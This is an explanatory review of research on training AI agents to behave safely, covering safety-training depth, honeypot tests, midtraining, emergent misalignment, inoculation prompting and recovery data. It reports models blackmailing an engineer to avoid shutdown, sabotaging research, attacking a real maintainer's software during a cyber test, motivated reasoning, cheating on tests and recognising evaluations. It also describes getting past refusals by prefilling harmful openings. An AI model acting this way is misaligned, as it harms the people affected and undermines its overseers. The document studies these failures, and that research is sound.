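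On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In most tests that used more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on stories behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the copy trained on none. The copy trained on bad stories did better in one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, and the copy trained on good stories did better in a test of blackmail. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding problems that they could solve only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

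These results weaken the case for using such stories to make agents safe, at least in this amount and without safety training afterwards. OpenAI suggests that training on descriptions of either kind of failure may make such failures more noticeable to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later. Alternatively, the two sets of documents may teach much the same thing, since both describe the same dilemmas and discuss the option that the AI turned down. They differ mainly in which option it picks, and the later training may have mattered more than that difference.

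## Does safety fine-tuning on good responses fail outside its examples?

OpenAI's comparison left out safety training, in which developers fine-tune a model on conversations where an assistant behaves well. For example, the assistant might refuse to help with a burglary or answer a delicate medical question carefully. A language model's state is the text so far, so its path consists of the conversations in the safety data, including every partial reply. A model can leave the path by entering a new kind of situation, such as a long office task with access to email when all its examples were short chats. It can also leave the path partway through a familiar conversation, if its reply has begun badly.

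### Replies that begin badly

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with versions that had no safety training and found that they differed mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. A version of Llama 2 without safety training complied with 69% of harmful requests, but when the researchers began its reply with the opening words of a refusal, it complied with only 2% to 16%, depending on the words. A model could therefore look safe after learning little more than how to open a refusal.

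The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of the whole reply is then 0.0009, so an ordinary test will almost never find it. But if the opening is already there, by chance or because a user arranged it, the model finishes the reply nine times in ten.

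Qi and colleagues explain why the usual training leaves this gap. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model writes itself, so a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for continuing a harmful opening. On-policy data, the standard remedy for compounding error, misses these states because the model rarely reaches them on its own.

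To fix this, the researchers used a small set of recovery trajectories. They trained Llama 2's chat model to refuse 256 harmful requests, half the time from a clean start and half the time after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The original model continued with harmful content after 42% to 57% of these harmful openings, depending on their length, while the retrained model did so after 3% to 5%. The original model had already trained on many refusals from a clean start, so the harmful openings probably account for most of the improvement. Like the recovery examples in the corridor, these examples contain nothing about consequences, such as what a harmful answer does to anyone.

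The weakness persists in models newer than Llama 2. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly preference training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, a method that trains in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, averaged over three models. How far into a reply safety training has an effect evidently still depends on the training method.

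A model that continues a bad reply may still have the information it needs to stop. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers interrupted replies with the marker that normally opens the model's turn and examined the model's internal activity at that point. The later the interruption, the more clearly this activity distinguished harmful text from harmless text. Some of this is expected, since a longer reply contains more evidence. But the signal shouldn't be there if the model continues merely because it fails to recognise harm.

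### Ten thousand refused temptations

New situations have been harder to handle than bad openings. In one of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude works as an email agent at a fictional company and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without software tools.

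*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. The researchers measured progress with *honeypots*, tests that offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave. On three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

The researchers first generated scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned the model on those. For the second dataset, they gave the assistant extra instructions while it wrote its replies, such as to oppose deception and be open about its uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted every temptation, but it usually discussed the ethics of the situation too. In the third dataset, the user faces the dilemma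 rather than the assistant. The user typically has a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives advice.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declines the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Declines and reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
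| Advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so dataset size does not explain the differences.

Lack of coverage does not explain the second row of the table either, at least if coverage means having seen similar situations. Training on the 10,000 transcripts removed only about a third of the misaligned actions, even though the transcripts closely resembled the tests. Training on the advice data, which looked nothing like the tests, removed nearly all of them with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens as the largest honeypot set. If coverage were the explanation, the transcripts would be expected to work better than the advice data.

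One reason may be that the first dataset contained little new for the model to learn. Claude wrote the replies in its usual manner, and Sonnet 4 already declined 78% of the time, so a lot of the training repeated what the model would have done anyway. The instructions made the replies different from the model's usual ones, which would make them more informative even if the ethical reasoning had no special value.

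### What made the advice work

Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice data with a long procedure:

1. Divide Claude's *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants the model to have, into sections.
2. Generate a scenario for a section, in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve the message.
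5. Have Claude write a reply, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section and rewrite the reply to fit it as well as possible.

Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of misaligned actions to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, close to the model's starting rate. Conversations about other people's dilemmas therefore help little by themselves, and most of the effect depends on how good the replies are.

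Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their experiments support this, but step 6 could have changed the advice, tone and level of detail as well as the reasons. A cleaner test would keep the rewritten advice and delete only its explanations. It would also help to know whether the explanations need to describe consequences, such as a threat ruining a man's marriage, or state principles, such as that people should not coerce each other.

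The model's words suggest that it already had information about consequences. In a typical passage, a model that chose blackmail acknowledges that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and then argues that its main goal justifies it. The plan also depends on correctly predicting that the engineer would fear exposure. After training on the advice data, the model considered several options, noted what the threat would do to the engineer, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. It gave more weight to facts it could already have worked out.

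Training on the honeypot scenarios also made them less useful as a warning, because it lowered the scores on the honeypots without reducing misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment. The model trained on advice did best on that assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

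### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or another part of training, such as the part that builds skills, might have encouraged it. The third explanation, which they think is largely right, is that the model fell back on habits from pretraining in situations that safety training didn't cover. On this account, Claude treats the test as the start of a dramatic story about an AI and continues it the way such stories usually go.

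If this account is right, better stories should help even if nothing else changes. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction in which an AI follows the constitution, and then on ordinary chats. Misaligned actions fell significantly, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other honeypots. In a larger experiment, stories together with documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Tice and colleagues found a similar effect with documents about well-behaved AIs, which changed a base model's choices more when they came later in training.

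Safety training also improved when its settings became more varied. The researchers took chats containing harmful requests and added descriptions of software tools and longer, more complicated background instructions. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these chats still improved the honeypot results faster than training on the plain chats did. This is good evidence for gaps in coverage, because the new examples added more settings but no further explanation of right and wrong.

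The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the special documents. But that training used environments chosen to teach harmlessness, so it can't show what happens when a model spends most of its training earning rewards for finished code.

A model may also behave differently because it is playing a different character, or *persona*. In the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The facts and available actions were the same, so the name shouldn't have mattered if the model's only problem was ignorance of consequences. But the rate was still fairly high under the name Claude, so persona can't be the whole explanation. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when the researchers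 asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think".

The persona account is similar to the account based on pretraining habits. It holds that safety training ties good behaviour to an assistant called Claude in a chat, so a scenario that doesn't look like a chat may bring out a different character from the pretraining data. Both accounts predict that more varied examples will help, and both could be true even if the model understands the effects of blackmail.

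### One set of examples, two sets of values

Examples can also leave open which values they express, however many there are. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same chats, in which the assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Either a liking for affordable things or a liking for American things would explain these preferences. Before this fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained them by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

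This is the problem of two worlds and one record again, but the uncertainty is about values rather than the effects of actions. Trying another action would not resolve it, because the answer depends on what the developers want, so they have to state it. Lampinen and colleagues' agents likewise learned from written explanations whether shape or texture mattered.

*Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and a *model spec* is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave. Li and colleagues midtrained models on invented documents discussing such a spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that complied with it. In tests where an email agent discovers that its company may replace it, the two stages together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Fine-tuning without midtraining, on conversations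 that included written-out reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

The fine-tuning conversations were very different from the test, but the spec was closer to it. The spec discussed fear of termination and the temptation to protect one's goals at any cost, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Models trained on it had read about the relevant temptation but hadn't seen it acted out. Explaining the values first, through midtraining, greatly reduces the fine-tuning data needed. But one of the two models eventually did about as well without midtraining, given enough fine-tuning examples with written-out reasoning (the largest set had 80,000).

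*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) found that such results are fragile. The models chose crews for trading ships, and midtraining taught them either to follow a charter of rules or to maximise profit. All then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first cut this to 13%. In chat, the two versions of the charter model discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often.

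In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Models learned those five perfectly with or without midtraining. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. That gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the midtraining documents that showed the two rules in action with descriptions of the same total length.

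These experiments separate two problems that safety researchers often discuss together. In the first experiment, the examples covered the task well but were consistent with two motives. In the second, they left out some of the rules. Explaining the intended values helped with both problems but solved neither. Baines and colleagues caution that the leading companies may do midtraining differently. The fictional shipping charter also differs from ethics, because a model has been trained on many texts about honesty and harm before fine-tuning, but on none about the charter's rules.

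They also found a model that knew the rule but didn't follow it. After reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task, a model that writes out its reasoning often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the most profitable crew anyway.

### When a model's answers and actions disagree

A more serious case of this kind occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model instead tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI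 cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

The model had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the incident a case of ignorance about consequences. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for the institute by replaying the incident in simulation. They found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

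A model on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

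The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. The earlier clarifications about who would get hurt had changed the model's answers but not its actions. If ignorance of the consequences had been the main cause, those clarifications should have been enough to stop the attacks.

The model's belief was not entirely stable, though. Järviniemi and colleagues asked the model about the maintainer after every turn, and as the task went on it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had no new evidence for this. Its arguments were poor. For instance, it took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a planted target, when many real programmers use them. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning",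 meaning that the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task.

So the model may sometimes have acted on a false belief that it had reached through its own reasoning. More examples of what attacks do to their victims would probably not have corrected that belief. In many other runs, harm never came up. When models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model.

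Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause harm. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between answer and action. The comparison also relies on what the models wrote, which may not reflect what determined their actions.

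Weak generalisation is still a possible cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of Anthropic's training. Their suggestion fits what Kutasov and colleagues found when Claude's safety data consisted almost entirely of chats. Training would then cover good answers in conversation, but good conduct at the fiftieth step of a hacking exercise would be off-path. A model can have this kind of gap in its behaviour without lacking the relevant knowledge.

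If so, explaining the reasons for good behaviour has not fully closed the gap. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had applied their techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 came out a month later, so it presumably had this training.

Later models did better in a set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement could come from better values or from better recognition of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

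In Li and colleagues' experiments, models showed a milder form of motivated reasoning, reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify harmful actions. With a spec that only stated the rules, one model did this 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules cut the figure to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules cut it to 2%. For a second model, the figures were 6%, 2% and zero. Explanations seem to make rules harder to reinterpret in this way, at least when the test covers a subject the spec discusses.

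Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the underlying cause is training that rewards finished tasks. A model that concludes without checking that a shortcut is harmless will finish more tasks than one that stops to check, so training may favour convenient conclusions whether or not they are true. Their evidence is indirect. If they are right, better examples of good behaviour would compete with a reward for ignoring them. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

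## How can a safety dataset show bad behaviour without teaching it?

Records of mistakes can teach a model things that good demonstrations leave out, but the model may also copy the mistakes and misbehave on tasks far removed from the one in the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that first showed this. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad misbehaviour that results from training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the questions resembled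 coding tasks.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset caused broad misbehaviour in the original tests, so the effect depends on more than the code itself.

Wang and colleagues got the same effect with bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", had the strongest control over the misbehaviour. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned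 models behave better. On this account, bad examples strengthen a kind of character that the model learned in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and found stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how differently a model represents a test question and the bad training data. The greater the difference, the less evil the model's answer was after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, which probably makes the relation look tighter than it is for single questions. Changing only the format of the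 data, for example by rewriting medical advice as Python functions, cut misbehaviour by 52.5% on average. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such relation between the difference and how evil their answers were.

Both accounts could be partly right, since one is about what fine-tuning strengthens and the other is about where the effect appears. The distance account is more useful to someone designing a dataset, because it implies that an agent trained on bad file handling is most likely to misbehave when it works with files.

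Diluting the bad data can hide the problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary helpful chat. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Training on good data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful chats, the rate with the Python prompt was 0.41%. Wang and colleagues had found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misbehaviour in their tests. Such quick repairs may be misleading, though. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports them, but attributes most of the effect to a difference in length between the good and bad responses.

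### What the model learns to write

In all of these experiments, the model trained to produce the bad behaviour itself. A dataset can include bad behaviour in other ways:

| Kind of example | What the model sees | What it learns to write | What it can learn from this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked mistake | A full transcript, errors included | The sound steps only | How to work after an error |
| Consequence record | A situation and an action | The result | What the action does |
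| Recovery | A job that has already gone wrong | The repair | How to notice and undo damage |
| Preference pair | A situation and two actions | The better action, in preference to the worse | Which action people prefer |
| Critique | A situation and a proposed action | A verdict with reasons | Why the action is wrong |
| Labelled text | A label such as "good" or "bad" | The text, good or bad | Which kind of text goes with which label |
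| Inoculated example | A request for the bad behaviour | The bad behaviour | Any useful skill in the response |

Only the last two train the model to write the bad behaviour.

### Masking the mistakes

*Loss masking* keeps a mistaken step in the transcript as context but removes it from the training objective. An agent could then learn from the repair of the report.txt mistake without learning to make it. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning problems, training a model only on the corrected continuation of a wrong partial solution.

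Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, tested masking on agents that analyse satellite data. They trained each model on 1,200 transcripts, 100 for each of 12 tasks. One set contained no errors. Another contained successful runs with mistakes and repairs, and the researchers used it both with and without masking. These are the results on 176 other tasks, in per cent:

| Training | 4B: tasks solved | 4B: actions causing errors | 8B: tasks solved | 8B: actions causing errors |
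|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 45.8 | 19.3 | 53.1 |
| Error-free runs | 33.5 | 57.4 | 35.2 | 57.8 |
| Runs with mistakes, unmasked | 37.5 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 23.7 |
| Runs with mistakes, masked | 41.5 | 31.6 | 46.6 | 18.0 |

Training on flawless runs made both models cause errors more often. For the 8B model, most of the improvement over flawless runs came from including mistakes and repairs at all, and masking added only 1.7 points, or three tasks. For the 4B model, masking added four points, or seven tasks. The flawless runs may also have been less varied, since people had checked that each followed a correct path. Some of the gap between the datasets may therefore have nothing to do with errors. This doesn't affect the comparison between masked and unmasked runs, which use identical transcripts.

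*SWE-Lego* (2026) found a similar benefit in software repair, where masking raised the share of bugs fixed by 2.0 percentage points for an 8B model and 2.2 for a 32B model. It detects mistakes by searching the terminal's output for error messages. This would miss some of the worst mistakes, because a command that deletes a colleague's folder may print nothing. Checking whether the whole job succeeded isn't enough either. Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDisaster*, point out that an agent can break rules and still succeed if later steps make up for it, and that copying such runs teaches an agent to tolerate violations.

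Masking every step of a failed run would waste its good steps. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports training models on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. A 32B student trained on these runs solved 16.1% of its test tasks, slightly more than the 15.4% it solved after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6. But an 8B student trained on the same failed runs solved only 3.5%, compared with 10.5% after training on DeepSeek's successful runs.

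Masking can also weaken a model's knowledge of outcomes. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) trained a robot model to choose actions and predict their results. When the researchers masked only the actions in failed attempts, the robot succeeded more often, but the gap between the values the model predicted for successes and failures shrank from 0.067 to 0.031. Predictions and choices are therefore worth testing separately.

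### Results, repairs and reasons

A consequence record reverses the mask, so the action is context and the model is trained to predict the result. In Zhang and colleagues' *Early Experience*, agents improved with this kind of training. The result should come from running the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where damage doesn't matter, not from a language model's guess.

The best evidence for including recoveries is Hu and colleagues' matched control, in which training on recovery runs helped computer-use agents far more than training on successful runs of the same workflows. But an agent can also learn to repair things that aren't broken. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), a robot learns corrective movements from people, and a gate controls when it applies them. Without the gate, the robot's success rate from normal starting positions fell from 80% to 70%. A dataset should therefore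 include histories where the right response is to check and carry on.

Preference pairs show the model which action is better but not what either would cause. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) combines them with recovery by inserting a wrong action and its correction before an expert's step. The inserted mistake never changes which next action is right, so the model could do well by ignoring it. This would poorly prepare an agent that has deleted something and should restore it next.

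A critique can connect an action's result to a reason for avoiding it. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent whose training records include the student's action, a teacher's score and explanation, and the action the teacher took instead. The report explains the reasoning behind this design but doesn't test the effect of the teacher's explanations alone. Kutasov and colleagues' results with ethical advice suggest that critiques are promising, but a model that can explain a rule may still break it.

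### Asking for the bad behaviour

Sometimes developers can't separate the good behaviour from the bad because both are in the same response, as when well-documented code has a security hole. Labels and inoculation let them train on the whole response and try to control when the model shows the bad behaviour.

*Conditional training* labels text by quality. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored pretraining text with a model of human preferences, then trained language models to predict the text given its score. When using the model, the developer asks for text with a good score. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and preserved performance on other tasks. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) lists exceptions.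 Models trained with a method that directly lowers the probability of bad text were better at resisting attempts to provoke toxic output, and filtering out the bad text worked better on a coding test.

*Inoculation prompting* uses an instruction instead of a label. Developers train the model with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove that instruction before the model is used. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training should change the model's default behaviour less.

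Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. This nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention bad behaviour didn't prevent it. But models trained with the malicious instruction still had the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, even when the instruction was removed. For an agent that must not delete shared files, the narrow habit of deleting them is the main danger.

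A more specific instruction can suppress the narrow habit too. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on programs that cheat by passing only the visible test. When the instruction asked for such programs, the models learned to cheat less and wrote more correct solutions. The instructions that best brought out the bad behaviour before training also tended to inoculate best. But in a test of excessive agreement with users, just changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often fail to bring out harmful behaviour at all, possibly because the model refuses to follow them.

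The behaviour also remains available after training. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated a model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and the unwanted character could return even when a prompt told the model never to adopt one. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best bring a behaviour back are those the model represents most like its training prompts, even if they are worded differently. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which marks bad material with a special token, prompts mentioning a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51. This matters for agents because developers often run them in sandboxes.

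In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the instruction with a new token that users can't type, and remove the token before release. In one test with dangerous sports advice, a model trained with an earlier inoculation method gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed the English instruction, compared with 0.1% for a model trained with their method. Their method failed to prevent sycophancy and harassment. It also hides the behaviour rather than deleting it, and on two of three models an attacker with access to the weights could bring some of it back.

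Training on written-out reasoning also helps. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, the inoculation prompt produced misalignment 6.3% of the time when they removed the reasoning from the training responses and 3.1% when they kept it. They also report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

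In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied datasets where only 5% of examples were clean. They repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of training, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and inoculated the other examples. The bad behaviour then appeared less often under ordinary prompts in all six setups. A control that repeated the same examples equally often but inoculated all of them did worse.

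Their results also show that mislabelling bad examples as clean made the bad behaviour much more common, whereas mislabelling clean examples as bad had little effect, so doubtful examples should be treated as bad. A model trained only on a different set of clean examples still did best across ordinary prompts, so inoculation is a second choice for data that nobody can clean.

### An agent that must not delete shared files

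*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or exposing files, or of ways to make them do so. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. The damage was permanent in 40% of the cases where it was known whether it could be undone. People are more likely to report serious incidents, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary use, but they show what an office agent needs to learn.

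Suppose Priya asks an agent to free 20 GB on a team drive. Her own temporary files take up 6 GB. The largest old folder, "Q3 drafts", takes up 14 GB and belongs to the finance team. The agent may delete Priya's files but not shared ones. The dataset could include these four records.

The *demonstration* starts with Priya's request and a list of the files. The agent learns to check who owns each folder, delete her temporary files, and write: "I freed 6 GB. The other 14 GB is in a folder finance owns, so I left it alone and drafted a message asking whether they still need it."

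The *consequence record* starts from the same list and gives a command that deletes "Q3 drafts". The agent learns to predict what happened when somebody ran that command in a copy of the drive: "The command prints no warning. The folder disappears for all eleven people who use it, and the monthly finance report fails on its next run. The owner can restore the folder for 30 days."

In the *recovery*, the agent has already deleted the folder and gone on to sort photographs. The loss leaves out the deletion. The agent learns to stop sorting, restore the folder, check that every file and permission is back, and tell Priya and the owner: "I deleted a finance folder by mistake. I have restored it and checked the contents, but anyone who had a file open should look for missing changes."

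The *critique* contains a proposal to delete the folder because nobody has opened it since March. The agent learns to write: "Do not delete it. Priya can't give permission for files that belong to finance, and an old file may still be in use. Ask the owner and say how much space is needed."

The data must also contain correct deletions, or the agent may learn to refuse them all. The tests in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) include cases where a policy requires the agent to remove an account, as well as protected and ambiguous cases. That study is also a reason to choose the demonstrator carefully, since it examines how habits such as deletion can pass from a teacher model to a student even when an auditor has removed every transcript that hints at them.

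### A mixture of 10,000 examples

The numbers in this mixture are illustrative, and no experiment has shown them to be the best. Each control replaces one ingredient and leaves the rest unchanged:

| Ingredient | Examples (illustrative) | Share | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, including permitted deletions | 5,500 | 55% | – |
| Consequence records for good and bad actions | 1,500 | 15% | Results of the expert's actions only |
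| Recoveries, with mistakes masked | 1,200 | 12% | Successful runs of the same jobs |
| Undamaged histories that need only a check | 300 | 3% | More recoveries |
| Critiques of good and bad proposals | 800 | 8% | The same verdicts without reasons |
| Ordinary chat on other subjects | 700 | 7% | More demonstrations |

The control for consequence records still gives the agent practice at prediction, so a difference in results would show the value of including bad actions. Some of those actions should start several steps away from the expert's path, because random single mistakes rarely lead that far. Another training set should use the same recoveries without the mask, and one more should use only demonstrations. With the full mixture and the five controls in the table, there are eight training sets, or 24 runs at three random seeds per set.

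All the runs should train on the same number of tokens. If a recovery has 2,000 tokens in the loss and a consequence record has 100, the 1,200 recoveries contribute 2.4 million tokens and the 1,500 consequence records only 150,000. Replacing recoveries with an equal number of short examples would then test the combined effect of less training and different content.

The mixture contains no inoculated examples or labelled bad text. The developers are writing this data themselves, so they can keep bad actions out of the training targets. Preference pairs could follow in a later stage, with their own control.

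### Testing the agent

All tests should run in a sandbox, with folders and jobs that don't appear in the training data. The original model should take the same tests.

In the first test, the agent takes over a task after a mistake has already been made. It starts immediately after a shared folder has disappeared, or five or 25 steps later, with no hint that anything is wrong. An equal number of the starting states should be undamaged, to catch an agent that suspects errors everywhere. The scores should count errors noticed, complete repairs and false alarms separately.

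The detour test is modelled on Vafa and colleagues' taxi experiment. It replaces some of the office agent's commands with other permitted ones, such as opening the wrong folder or moving a file. Replacing 1% and then 10% of commands would show whether the agent can still finish the job without touching shared files.

The next test asks for predicted consequences separately from choices. In one run, the agent receives a file list and a command and predicts the result. In another, it starts from the same list and acts freely. Comparing the two answers helps to identify the problem:

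| | Leaves shared files alone | Deletes shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the damage | The intended result | Ignorance is an unlikely cause, and more consequence records probably won't help |
| Does not predict the damage | Safe by habit, which a detour may disrupt | Ignorance is a possible cause, so add consequence records and test again |

The order matters, because a question about damage could remind the agent to be careful. The two runs should therefore share no history.

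Lastly, the developers should look for misbehaviour in unrelated settings by asking open questions about power, money and health. They should ask the same questions in plain chat and in prompts that resemble file lists or terminal sessions, since Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour that appeared only in formats close to the training data. Small samples can miss rare misbehaviour. If it occurs in 0.41% of answers, a test of 100 answers will miss it about two times in three, while a test of 800 will miss it only about 4% of the time.

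The tests are worth repeating after any further training, because some of the safety gains may be lost. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness.

### Where expert data alone is better

Demonstrations of good behaviour are enough for some jobs. An agent that renames scanned invoices in one folder meets few new situations, and examples of recovering from mistakes might only make it hesitate. Adding more demonstrations is also simpler when clean data are plentiful and tests that start after a mistake show no weakness.

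A model needs to know less about harmful actions if something outside it reliably blocks them. If the file system rejects any attempt to delete a shared file, the agent only has to accept the refusal and ask a person. This works only if the system also blocks every other way of doing the same damage, such as overwriting the file with an empty one. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes agents that lose data by overwriting originals or resetting a workspace during ordinary tasks.

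Some failures, such as wiping a hospital's records, are too damaging or dangerous to cause for a training example, and a simulation may get the consequences wrong. Expert demonstrations with strict permissions and human approval are safer in these cases, and written warnings can supply some of the knowledge that demonstrations leave out.

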